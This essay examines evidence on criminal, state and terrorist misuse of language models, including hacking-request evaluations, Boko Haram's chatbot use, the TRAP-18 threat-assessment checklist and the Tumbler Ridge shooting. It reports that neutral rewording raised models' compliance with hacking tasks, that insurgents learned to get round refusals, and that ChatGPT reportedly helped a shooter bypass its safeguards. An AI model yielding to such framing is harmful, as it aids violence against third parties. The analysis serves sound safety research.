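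After a major biological or chemical attack, the attacker's history would be more informative about motive than the model he used. If he had attempted such an attack for years and succeeded only with AI, that would support Klempner's view that capability had been the limit. If he had shown no interest until he heard what models could do, capability would have affected the number of attempts as well as their success. A group that had previously used bombs might have switched weapons without becoming any more willing to kill. And if the attacker was another specialist with his own laboratory, the model might have made little difference.

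## Records of how criminals, states and armed groups use models

Most attacks in the historical record took place before anyone had a capable language model, so they can't show how attackers use one. Since then, fraudsters, hackers, state-backed groups and armed movements have all used models, and some have left records of doing so. These records are the most direct check on misuse evaluations because they can show whether people ask for the kinds of help that evaluators test. They are also badly incomplete, since most of these users try to hide what they do.

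### Could it, how well, and does anyone?

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, sort evidence about malicious use into three kinds: whether a given system could contribute to a given harm at all (plausibility), how well it does so (performance), and whether people use it that way in practice (observed use). Red-teaming mostly tests plausibility, which a single success is enough to establish. Benchmarks and uplift trials measure performance. Researchers can study plausibility and performance without knowing anything about real attackers, but to study observed use they need to find some.

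Performance, as Goldstein and Sastry define it, includes cost and reliability as well as quality. They cite a 2023 study of how much money a propagandist would save by using a language model, which depends partly on how many of its texts are usable. A simple version of the calculation is

cost per usable post = (cost of generating a draft + cost of checking it) ÷ share of drafts that are usable.

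Suppose a propagandist pays a human writer $5 a post. A language model can generate drafts for almost nothing, but checking each one costs $1. If half of the drafts are usable, each usable post costs $2, and the propagandist saves money by switching to the model. If only one in ten is usable, each costs $10, and the human writer is cheaper. This comparison predicts his choice only if he wants to save money. A government that cares more about secrecy might keep its human writers in both cases, for fear that the company running the model would notice the campaign.

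To describe observed use, Goldstein and Sastry ask what people do with the system, who they are, and how often they do it. In their invented example, researchers worry that terrorists will use a model to devise a chemical weapon. The terrorists might instead use it to plan the timing, location and communications of an ordinary attack, while a state with little knowledge of chemistry asks the questions about chemicals. One terrorist asking once would also be a very different problem from dozens of groups asking routinely.

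Security analysts have misjudged adversaries before. In the 1980s, American officials feared that if the source code for encryption became public, the Soviets would break into US networks. Instead, the threat came from criminals who used encryption to hide what they were doing. More testing of the software would not have corrected the forecast, because the officials had misjudged who would want encryption and why. Goldstein and Sastry attribute some such errors to "mirroring", in which analysts assume that adversaries will do what the analysts would do.

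### Who gets into the records

A company that runs its own model can examine what users ask and how the model answers, so its threat reports are a good source on what attackers want help with. But the company sees only its own users, has to recognise the misuse, and decides which cases to publish. It may trace an account to an internet address without learning who used the account. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect attackers to move to open-weight models if these keep up with closed ones, because the safeguards on open-weight models are easier to get past. Developers would then see less of the misuse, and independent security analysts would have to find more of it.

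Other sources have different gaps.

| Source | What it shows best | Whom it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' monitoring | What users asked and what they got | Users of open-weight models, and people whose requests look innocent |
| Forums, leaks and published propaganda | What people discuss, sell or want others to see | Groups that keep their plans private |
| Forensic work on devices and malicious code | What a known suspect or attack involved | People nobody has caught |
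| Interviews | Why people used a model and what they thought of it | Active members, and anyone unwilling to talk |

Interviews and journalism can reveal things that technical work would probably miss. Goldstein and Sastry cite a CNN investigation which found that workers hired to spread disinformation in Ghana used phones instead of laptops and shared a rent-free apartment. Police files also cover lone suspects, such as a teenager arrested in Montreal who, according to ICCT's *Tell me how to make a bomb*, may have used AI to plan a school attack.

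These gaps can badly distort a count. Suppose 900 careless amateurs and 100 skilled state operators misuse a model in a year, and the developer notices 40% of the amateurs but only 5% of the operators. Its records will contain 360 amateurs and five operators, so state operators will make up 10% of the misusers but only about 1.4% of the known cases. If better monitoring doubles the number of misusers caught the next year, the records will show twice as many cases even though nobody has changed their behaviour.

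Records are therefore much better evidence that a use occurs than of how common it is. They also tend to show what someone asked more clearly than why, unless the person gave a reason or an investigator found out who they were.

### Ordinary questions from hackers

Developers' reports from 2024 and early 2025 described attackers who used chatbots for fairly mundane work, such as debugging code, writing basic scripts and researching victims. Many misuse tests did not resemble this work. According to Lukošiūtė and Swanda, some gave a model hacking puzzles to solve alone, and others used requests so openly criminal that real attackers would be unlikely to send them.

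They therefore wrote 100 requests for help with small tasks that hackers do during an attack, based on the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. Each request had one version that revealed the malicious purpose and another that described the task neutrally and in more detail, sometimes with a cover story such as being a system administrator. For comparison, they used 40 blunt requests about cybercrime from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. They ran every request five times on three leading models of the time.

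| Model | Complied with HarmBench requests | Complied when the purpose was clear | Complied when the wording was neutral | Answered neutral requests correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 81% | 90% | 33% |

Claude complied with 93% of the neutral requests, but an evaluator who used only the HarmBench requests would have concluded that it nearly always refused to help hackers. Refusing the neutral requests would have blocked many honest users, because somebody who wants to wipe a disk beyond recovery may be either protecting his privacy or destroying evidence.

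The result also shows that a test can go wrong by misjudging how attackers phrase their requests, as well as how skilled they are. Attackers have no reason to announce that they are attackers. An evaluator needs records of real requests to learn how attackers word them, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda had to rely on their own guesses and the catalogue. They call their results preliminary. None of their requests dealt with getting into a network or moving between computers once inside, and their automatic grading could mark a correct answer wrong if it used unexpected wording.

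They then concluded that this help created a moderate risk. It saved attackers time and helped them learn, but it didn't let them attack many more victims at once, and people needed some technical knowledge to use it. High compliance and fair accuracy alone might have suggested a higher risk, but the researchers rated it lower based on their own judgment, not a count of attackers. They said a much more accurate open-weight model without safety training would worry them more. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so the figures no longer describe what attackers can get, though the method is still useful.

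### The phishing puzzle

Lukošiūtė and Swanda give four reasons for attackers to adopt an AI tool: lower costs, more victims at once, ease of use and better evasion of defences. Writing phishing emails with a language model seems to offer all four advantages, so one might have expected a large increase in phishing after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Early figures don't show an increase in phishing attributable to language models. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded no notable increase in reported phishing from 2022 to 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts attacks independently, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a provider of free domain names. Its count then stayed roughly stable into 2024.

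The Freenom episode suggests that the supply of free web addresses had limited phishing more than the labour of writing emails had. If so, a model that writes better emails would do little to increase phishing. Similarly, in the laboratory trial, models helped most with a step that many novices could already complete.

Another possible explanation is Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers prefer unconvincing emails, because only gullible people answer them. The scammer's profit can be written as

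profit = victims who pay × payment − replies × cost of pursuing each reply.

In an invented example, each victim pays a scammer $2,000, and the scammer spends $30 worth of time on each person who replies. A convincing email brings many more replies, but most of the extra people who reply become suspicious later.

| Email | Replies | Victims who pay | Profit at $30 per reply | Profit at $1 per reply |
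|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 1,000 | 10 | −$10,000 | $19,000 |
| Suspicious | 50 | 8 | $14,500 | $15,950 |

At $30 per reply, the scammer loses money with the convincing email and should send the suspicious one. But if a chatbot can carry on the conversations at $1 per reply, the convincing email becomes the better choice. Lukošiūtė and Swanda mention that models might automate scams of this kind, in which criminals spend a long time gaining a victim's trust. A test of email writing could therefore look irrelevant for years and then become relevant because models had improved at holding conversations. An evaluator who understood how the scammer makes money could predict this.

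The flat figures are weaker evidence than they appear. More convincing emails should raise the number of people who fall for each attack, which a count of attacks doesn't measure. Losses and the number of victims would be more informative, though both depend on many things besides AI. Criminals may also have needed time to change their habits, in which case the figures would rise slowly later. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in support of this possibility.

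All of these figures end in 2024, so the puzzle covers only the first two years after ChatGPT. They do not show whether models affected phishing in 2025 or 2026, when the models were far better and criminals had had longer to try them. The puzzle also can't be assumed to extend to cybercrime in general, because in January 2025 the security company Check Point published evidence that ransomware groups were using language models to write code.

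### From 12,000 attempts to 50 tests

Google had a much larger collection of cases than most evaluators. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) starts with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks. Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, had catalogued these attempts from more than 20 countries. Rodriguez and colleagues combined them with a large set of records of other cyber incidents.

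From this material they chose seven typical attacks, giving priority to those with the greatest expected harm. They wanted the set to cover a range of methods (such as phishing and ransomware), targets, and motives (money, secrets or disruption). They compare the set to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. Statisticians can't track every price, so they track the prices of things people typically buy and update the list as habits change.

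They then divided each attack into stages, from studying the target to achieving the final aim, and looked for bottlenecks, the stages where attackers need the most time, labour or expertise, or find it hardest to repeat the work on many targets. A model that makes such a stage much easier could change how often people attempt the whole attack. Suppose an attack takes 200 hours, including 150 to find a flaw in the victim's software and 10 to write an email. Halving the time for the first task saves 75 hours and halving it for the second saves five, although a test could show the same improvement for both.

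Rodriguez and colleagues built 50 new challenges covering the stages of an attack and kept them unpublished, so no model could have seen the answers in training. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12: both trivial challenges, six of eight easy ones, four of 28 medium ones, and none of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded in 209 of 1,270 runs, or about 16%. They concluded that the model couldn't carry out a whole attack or give much help with a serious one, and that models of the time mainly let attackers work faster and on a larger scale. That model is now old, so the scores matter less than how Google chose the tasks.

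Rodriguez and colleagues found that models could contribute a lot to avoiding detection, disguising malicious code and keeping access to a network after a break-in. Other evaluators had studied these abilities much less, concentrating on finding and exploiting software flaws. How much these abilities matter depends on the attacker's goal. A spy may want to read a ministry's email for years without anyone noticing, whereas a ransomware gang needs to stay hidden only until it has locked the files and is ready to demand payment.

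Attackers' motives thus influenced what Google's researchers chose to test, but the tests themselves still measured capability. The researchers didn't have to guess each user's motive, and a score on a given challenge means the same thing whoever the attacker is. This is probably the easiest way to use evidence about attackers, and other developers could copy it if they had similar records.

But a set built from past cases shares their weaknesses. Google based its estimates of likelihood on known state-backed groups, so its set may represent amateurs less well. The 12,000 cases are also attempts to use AI, not successful attacks, and they come from people who thought the models available at the time were worth trying. A better model could attract people who want something quite different. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to keep updating the set, but updates can only reflect changes in behaviour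 after they happen.

### The same request for different ends

The known users' motives help explain what kinds of help they sought. People after money have used models for phishing and writing ransomware, and any savings add to their profit. State-backed hackers want secrets or political influence, and a government that can already afford good hackers may care more about pursuing many targets at once than about cutting costs. Google's reports show that such groups also use ordinary chatbots, often for the same routine technical tasks as other users.

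Criminals, states and armed groups could all ask a model to debug a script. Their motives have more influence on what they do with the script, whom they use it against and when they stop. Knowing the motive therefore helps little in predicting a single request, but helps more in predicting harm from a group.

Antonia Juelich, who studies terrorism and technology at the University of Cambridge, writes in an article published by Homeland Security News Wire that the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, used Claude Code to write guidance software for a rocket instead of employing a software engineer. A programming benchmark could have measured whether a model was able to help with software of a given difficulty, but not whether a group with rockets would use it.

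### What Boko Haram wanted to know

The most detailed account of an armed group's use of models is Juelich's study of Boko Haram, an Islamist insurgency in Nigeria with two main factions, one of them aligned with the Islamic State. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in summer 2025 and early 2026. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* dates her report to 10 July 2026, and she wrote about the findings again in an article that December.

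According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, former members of the group described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other well-known models before, during and after operations. They asked how to use and repair captured weapons, how to make bombs more powerful, how to plan raids and what had gone wrong in failed ones. They also wanted to keep their activities secret and learn to arm drones.

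The group's members had decided to fight long before they used a chatbot, and they used it because they wanted to win more often and lose fewer of their own. One former commander told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you," and added that AI gave the group accuracy. Another former member recalled a raid in which 60 of 200 fighters died, and said the group had since learned with AI's help that it sometimes made sense to send only 20.

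Lukošiūtė and Swanda's four adoption factors only partly fit the Boko Haram case. The tools were easy to use, and a chatbot's advice is cheaper than a weapons expert's. But danger to the attacker's own life, which seems to have mattered a lot to Boko Haram, isn't among the four factors, perhaps because hackers rarely face it. In the choice rule from the study of attackers' decisions, this danger is part of the cost c. A model can lower that cost without making an attack more likely to succeed, and an uplift trial that counts only successes would not detect the change.

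Broekaret and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, describe Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that the technologies violent extremists adopt are typically easy to get, fairly cheap and easy to carry. A chatbot account fits this description better than a laboratory does.

Both factions also organised their use of the models well. Foreign jihadist trainers came to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders, and about 30 to 50 people attended one session. Each faction set up units that managed paid accounts, asked the models questions and passed the answers to commanders. Lower-ranking fighters generally had to send their questions up the chain of command. Models sometimes refused, and trained members learned ways to get around the refusals or asked outside trainers for help.

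Before this study, experts mostly observed the group's use of AI from the outside. In June 2025 GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, described terrorist groups' use of AI in Africa as emerging and unsophisticated, citing an article on the Islamic State faction's use of AI to edit videos and written messages. Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* explains that researchers had relied largely on traces in forums and messaging groups. Propaganda is overrepresented in those traces because the group wants people to see it but has reason to hide questions about bombs.

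### How far to trust the interviews

Interviews have their own selection effects. These 27 people had left the group and were willing to speak to a researcher, who had spent years gaining that kind of trust. Some may have exaggerated what they knew or played down their own part. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves, so some of what the interviewees said about AI may have been second-hand. One told Juelich that there was nothing the group hadn't received an answer on, while others described refusals. Both could be true if the group eventually got round every refusal, but the remark also sounds like the enthusiasm of someone who had come to trust the tools.

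The interviews are good evidence that both factions used AI for fighting as well as propaganda, because former members of both described similar arrangements. They are weaker evidence of how much AI helped. HSToday notes that Juelich did not measure the gain precisely and does not claim that any attack would have been impossible without AI. A commander who lost 60 men might have tried smaller units anyway. If, in a hypothetical comparison, raids by units with trained commanders succeeded 50% of the time and raids by other units 40%, the difference might be due to AI or to the group choosing its best commanders for the training. To tell which, researchers would also need to know how each commander had done before the training.

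Juelich found people with a real motive and learned what they had asked for, but had no comparison group to show whether the models affected their performance. Hong and colleagues could measure that effect in their uplift trial, but their volunteers had no wish to harm anyone.

### What the tests covered

Existing tests cover some of what Boko Haram sought. Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, for example, includes requests about explosives and operational security. Anthropic had also measured what models could do with conventional weapons and military targeting. According to Juelich's article, Anthropic found that models could do some tasks that only a few highly trained experts had been able to do before.

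Most official testing focused on other risks. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that agreements between the leading AI companies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, provide for pre-release tests on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The article found no plans to measure systematically how models respond to someone who wants help with terrorism as such. A conventional raid on an army base would also not meet OpenAI's "net new" rule, because the group could already carry one out in 2021.

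Some questions that help armed groups would be almost impossible to put on a list of dangerous capabilities. The Indian Express' *How terrorist groups are using AI to gain an edge in battle* reports that a trench stopped fighters on motorcycles from reaching a military base. They asked a chatbot how to jump it, practised, sometimes with fatal results, and later attacked successfully. A stunt rider could have asked the same question, and evaluators cannot test every harmless skill that an insurgent might use.

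Starting from the group's situation would be more practical. Anyone who knew that Boko Haram attacked fortified bases, captured unfamiliar weapons and lost many fighters could have guessed that it would ask a model about those things. Goldstein and Sastry had used ordinary attack planning as their example of an unexpected application two years before. They offered it as an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows that thinking about what terrorists need could produce the right idea without new intelligence.

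The usual test conditions also differed from those in the camps. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial worked alone and could not email anyone, and Tech Against Terrorism sent each request to each model only once. Boko Haram had trainers, specialists and time to try again. A safeguard that stops one novice might fail against such a group, even if every member knew less about AI than the testers. Juelich therefore wants companies to test their safeguards against users who share methods and return repeatedly. Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026), in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, similarly want safety work to follow how extremists use models in practice.

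### The argument that little has changed

In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026), Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin find limited evidence that language models have changed the nature of terrorism or significantly improved terrorists' capabilities, though they accept that models can make some terrorist activities more efficient, more accessible or larger in scale. They think speculation about worst cases has shaped many of the warnings.

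Glazzard and colleagues draw on the theory of affordances, which concerns what an object allows a person to do with it. They note that terrorists often find uses that a technology's designers never intended, and that they have a well-known preference for cheap and adaptable tools. On this view, a more advanced model doesn't automatically make terrorists more dangerous, because they have to find a use for it that suits them better than what they already do.

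Small Wars Journal (2026) summarised the article in early June, over a month before Juelich's report came out. Evidence was therefore lacking partly because people had not asked. Her interviews make it hard to maintain that terrorists use AI mainly for propaganda. They don't refute the broader claim, since she didn't measure the effect on the group's attacks, and Boko Haram's use of chatbots fits the preference for cheap and adaptable tools rather well. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* also reports that both factions use commercial products rather than their own systems. CSIS expects terrorists to keep relying on commercial and openly available tools.

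Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told Modern Ghana that he expects AI to act as a "force multiplier" that makes groups better at what they already do, and that he thinks new kinds of attack are less likely. How much harm this would add depends on how much a group was already doing. If a group killed 2,000 people a year and a model made its attacks 10% deadlier, another 200 people would die each year without any new weapon. The same 10% would add few deaths for a group whose attacks almost never succeed.

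So Glazzard and colleagues may be right about the nature of terrorism, and Juelich right to worry about its results. They disagree more directly about the size of the improvement, which neither side has measured. Nigerian military records of raids and casualties might help, if researchers could see them and knew when each unit received its training.

### Where tests and records disagree

Capability tests did best on hacking. They showed early on that models could write and correct code, and developers' reports and Google's cases confirm that attackers wanted this. But the records also included stages of an attack that evaluators had neglected. In phishing, the tests measured the models' ability correctly, but the figures up to 2024 showed no matching rise in attacks. For Boko Haram, the main problem was that evaluators had not tested many of the tasks the group cared about, and a better score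 on a virus test would not have revealed those tasks.

Biological and chemical attacks are the main harm that evaluators have warned about but that records have not yet shown on a catastrophic scale. Developers and government AI institutes now treat a major attack of this kind as a credible concern, according to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. Juelich found that Boko Haram's use of AI remained conventional, but some former members said they were open to weapons that could cause mass casualties. The group had seen what models could do for its ordinary attacks, so its members might be more willing to trust one with something harder.

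Finding no cases is less reassuring when cases are hard to detect. Suppose ten groups a year seek serious help with such a weapon from a company's model, and the company has a 30% chance of discovering each. The chance that it discovers none of them is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so a year without cases would be strong evidence that there aren't ten such groups. With only one group, the chance of finding nothing is 70%. A group that ran an open-weight model on its own computers wouldn't appear in the company's records.

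## How individuals who may turn violent are assessed

A developer that finds a worrying conversation in its records has to decide what to do about one person. Police officers, psychologists and employers have faced similar decisions for decades, and many of them use behavioural threat assessment, which means judging from conduct and circumstances whether a particular person is moving towards violence. The practice grew out of US Secret Service research into attacks on public figures. Threat assessors start with an individual whom somebody already finds worrying, whereas an analyst who models a group's goals may never learn its members' names.

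### Evidence about one person

Threat assessors deal with targeted violence, which a person plans in advance to achieve some aim. *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners* (Almond, Zamany and colleagues, 2026) points out that threat assessment doesn't work on someone who gives no sign of his intentions. When there are signs, assessors gather information from several sources and keep gathering it, because the danger can rise or fall within weeks.

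Suppose a man has lost his job and wants to make his old manager suffer. An assessor who received one of his angry emails would gather more information before deciding whether he will attack anyone. She might speak to his sister and former colleagues, look for police reports, and interview him if he agrees. She may call the police that day if he has begun to wait outside the manager's house, or just check on him again in a few months if he has found another job and stopped writing.

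Many assessors use structured professional judgement. They work through a fixed list of factors that research has linked to violence, then decide how much each one matters in the particular case. The list makes them less likely to overlook something, and they can still treat one alarming fact as decisive. However, two careful assessors can reach different conclusions from the same answers. Actuarial tools instead combine the answers using a formula.

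### The TRAP-18

The Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, is a checklist that the forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy developed for assessing people who might commit ideological violence on their own. It has eight warning behaviours, which may mean the danger is rising now, and ten longer-term characteristics. The assessor marks each as present, absent or unknown.

Among the warning behaviours, pathway behaviour means researching, planning or preparing an attack. Fixation is an intense preoccupation with a person or cause, and identification means seeing oneself as a warrior or as someone like earlier attackers. Novel aggression is a first violent act, which a person may commit to test whether he is capable of violence. An energy burst is an increase in activity related to the target. Leakage means telling a third party about an intention to do harm, while a directly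 communicated threat is made to the target. Last-resort behaviour is growing desperation in which violence seems the only option.

The table groups all 18 items by subject to show how much the list depends on motive. The grouping is not Meloy's, and a few items could go in another row.

| What the item concerns | Warning behaviours | Longer-term characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for acting | None | Personal grievance and moral outrage; framing by an ideology |
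| State of mind or personal traits | Fixation; identification; last-resort behaviour | Changes in thinking and emotion; mental disorder; greater creativity and innovation |
| What the person does or says | Pathway behaviour; novel aggression; energy burst; leakage; directly communicated threat | Dependence on a virtual community; history of criminal violence |
| Setbacks | None | Failure to join an extremist or other group; thwarted career goals; failure to form a lasting intimate relationship |

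Only two of the 18 items directly concern a person's reasons for acting, while seven concern what the person does or says. These counts don't show how much each item matters, which the assessor decides. But both motive items are among the longer-term characteristics, and an earlier study cited by Almond and colleagues suggests that these characteristics distinguish terrorist attackers from other people of concern less well than the warning behaviours do. This is plausible because many people have a grievance but very few prepare an attack.

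An assessor can still use motive to help judge whom the person might attack and what might calm him down. If the man who lost his job believes the company owes him a month's wages, paying him might do more good than a visit from the police.

### What people who made threats reported

Almond and colleagues studied whether warning behaviours tend to occur together and which best predict violence after a threat. They used Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small paid tasks, to recruit adults in the United States and Canada who said they had threatened a person, group or organisation between 2015 and 2020. They excluded people whose threat was part of an attack already under way, such as a robbery, and 88 others who gave inconsistent answers about their relationship to the victim. This left 257 participants.

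Of these, 133 said that they had gone on to commit or attempt physical violence, which was defined as anything from a shove to homicide. Twenty-four people reported an actual or attempted homicide. The violent group reported an average of 5.31 warning behaviours, compared with 2.05 for the others.

| Warning behaviour | Violent group (133) | Non-violent group (124) |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway behaviour | 68% | 19% |
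| Fixation | 67% | 31% |
| Energy burst | 65% | 17% |
| Novel aggression | 62% | 15% |
| Identification | 62% | 16% |
| Leakage | 61% | 14% |
| Last-resort behaviour | 61% | 19% |
| Directly communicated threat | 83% | 73% |

These percentages come from the counts that Almond and colleagues report. Their own percentages for the first seven behaviours are lower because they divided by all 257 people instead of by the size of each group.

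The same people tended to report several behaviours, so each one's separate effect is smaller than the figures in the table. On its own, pathway behaviour was associated with about 11 times the odds of violence. When Almond and colleagues also accounted for energy bursts and novel aggression, its odds ratio fell to 3.95 (95% confidence interval 1.88 to 8.26). The ratios for the other two were 3.49 and 2.91, and none of the remaining five behaviours significantly improved the prediction. Direct threats barely distinguished the groups, but everyone in the sample had made some kind of threat, so the sample was poorly suited to measuring the effect of direct threats.

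All of these results are associations. People reported both their warning signs and their violence in a single survey, after the events. A man who hit his neighbour may remember the weeks before as planning, while one who calmed down may remember only a bad mood. Almond and colleagues asked about behaviour before the violence but could not check that it came first. They want studies that record warning signs from the moment of a threat, before the outcome is known.

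Even if the memories behind them were perfect, these figures could not be used directly to predict violence. In this sample, 91 of the 114 people with pathway behaviour were violent, or 80%. But half of the whole sample was violent, which is probably far above the base rate, the share of all people making threats who become violent. If the base rate were 5%, 500 of every 10,000 people who make threats would become violent, and about 342 of those 500 would show pathway behaviour. About 1,762 of the other 9,500 would show it too. A person with pathway behaviour would then have a 16% chance of becoming violent. That is three times the average and a good reason to look more closely, but an assessor who predicted violence in every such case would be wrong about five times out of six.

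### ChatGPT and two trained coders

If language models could apply the TRAP-18 reliably, a company could assess many more people than human experts have time for. *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment* (Acklin, Topping and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT-4o with two trained human coders on one real, anonymised case. The researchers gave ChatGPT a short guide to the instrument and about 2,850 words of case material. ChatGPT took less than two minutes, while one coder took three hours and the other two and a half.

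They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the eight warning behaviours, ChatGPT and both humans agreed completely. On the ten longer-term characteristics, the two humans agreed on eight. Each had marked four as present and six as absent, so the agreement expected by chance was 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52, and their kappa was (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.58. ChatGPT's kappa was 0.62 with one human and 0.23 with the other.

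All the coders agreed on both motive items, marking the grievance as present and the ideology as absent. They disagreed on other items, such as whether the man depended on an online community. After Acklin and colleagues reworded one confusing item in ChatGPT's guide, ChatGPT's answer to that item matched the humans', but its answers to two other items also changed.

One case can't establish how well a model does in general. Both human coders co-wrote the study, as did Meloy, who owns the TRAP-18 and earns money from it. More importantly, the study compared the coders with one another and not with anything the man later did. If all three had misjudged him in the same way, kappa would still have been 1.

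### The account in Tumbler Ridge

Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user in British Columbia described scenes of gun violence. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and employees reviewed it. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. The managers decided the case did not meet the company's threshold, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI banned the account and did not tell the police.

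On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old user killed her mother and her 11-year-old stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge. She then killed five children and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself. WTOP's *Families of Canada school shooting victims sue OpenAI* (2026) reports that 25 people were injured.

OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. Once the attacker's name was public, the company discovered that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. In a letter to the Canadian government on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had loosened its criteria for telling the police, so that a case could qualify even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary added that mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult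 cases, and that OpenAI would refer the June account to the police if it found it today. Some of these changes had begun months earlier. *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said in April that he was "deeply sorry" it had not alerted the police.

Hindsight makes it easier for the company to say what it would do today. O'Leary does not say how many other accounts the company would report to the police under the new criteria. Canada's AI minister asked for some of that information. The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* reports that he wanted OpenAI to review a year of flagged messages again and asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess the new procedures.

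The old threshold also suited the case badly. The attack came eight months after the ban, so the managers may have been right in June that nothing was imminent. A threat assessor would normally treat the lack of an imminent threat as a reason to keep following the case. By closing the account, OpenAI would have lost its best view of what the user did next if she hadn't come back under another account.

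Other people had also seen warning signs. Mother Jones, which interviewed five leading threat assessors, describes the shooter's history of suicidal thoughts, involuntary hospital treatment and heavy use of violent material online. Police had once taken guns from the home and later returned them, though she used different guns in the attack. British Columbia has sued OpenAI, claiming that the company could have prevented the attack by following its reviewers' advice (Engadget, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Mother Jones says this is hard to know. If OpenAI had called, the police might have connected the conversations with what they already knew, or they might have done nothing.

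What the chatbot told her is less certain. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) summarises two later Mother Jones articles, which report that ChatGPT responded warmly to her interest in guns and helped her get around its own safeguards. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the first article does not describe its sources. Mother Jones' parent organisation is also suing OpenAI over copyright. Court records should soon make the claims easier to check. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California rejected OpenAI's request to keep the conversations sealed, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). She set 8 December as the date for filing the lawsuits with little removed except instructions for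 making weapons.

### What a test could have shown

Before release, OpenAI could have tested how ChatGPT responds to a teenager who keeps describing shootings, and whether it still discourages her after weeks of conversation. CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran a simpler test on ten chatbots, with researchers posing as users interested in violence. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. Only Anthropic's Claude consistently discouraged the users, doing so in 76% of its responses.

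A test of technical help would probably have produced less alarming results. People committed school shootings long before chatbots existed, and much of what such attackers ask is easy to find elsewhere. Mother Jones reports that the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University asked ChatGPT a basic question about his gun minutes before the attack. An uplift trial that compared ChatGPT with a search engine on that question would have found almost no difference. Such an attack also falls far below the level of harm that OpenAI's framework covers.

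No test of the model could have revealed that this user would attack. To predict that, OpenAI would have needed to know what had happened at her home and in hospital, and how her behaviour was changing. The automated system did flag her account in June, and the disputed decision was the one that people made afterwards. Evaluators could also have tested that step by giving reviewers realistic cases and checking which ones they would refer, but this would have tested the company's procedures rather than the model's capability.

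### A screen for 1.2 billion users

After Tumbler Ridge, people understandably want companies to report anyone who seems dangerous. To see what this would involve, suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users, 1,200 of whom are planning violence. Suppose also that an automated screen catches 99% of those 1,200 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else, which would be extraordinarily accurate for a test of human intentions.

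The screen would catch 1,188 of the people planning violence. It would also flag 0.1% of the 1,199,998,800 harmless users, or about 1.2 million people, so only about one flag in a thousand would be right. For half of the flags to be right, the screen could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless user in a million.

If the company told the police about everyone it flagged, the police would receive more than a thousand false reports for each true one. They would probably soon stop reading the reports, and some harmless people would get a frightening visit. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told Mother Jones that such monitoring produces "lots of false alarms" and that the police have also mishandled correct reports.

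Threat assessors can reply that their method should be used only to decide what to do about people who have already caused concern. Almond and colleagues recommend assessing anyone who shows a warning behaviour, if resources permit, and giving priority to those who show more. Responses range from a conversation or medical referral to a call to the police. Helping a desperate man find treatment is worthwhile even if he was never going to hurt anyone.

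A second stage of screening also raises the share of flagged cases that are true. For example, human reviewers might keep 90% of the true cases but only 1% of the false alarms.

| Stage | People planning violence | Other people | Share planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,200 | about 1.2 billion | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the screen | 1,188 | about 1.2 million | 0.1% |
| Kept by reviewers | 1,069 | about 12,000 | 8% |

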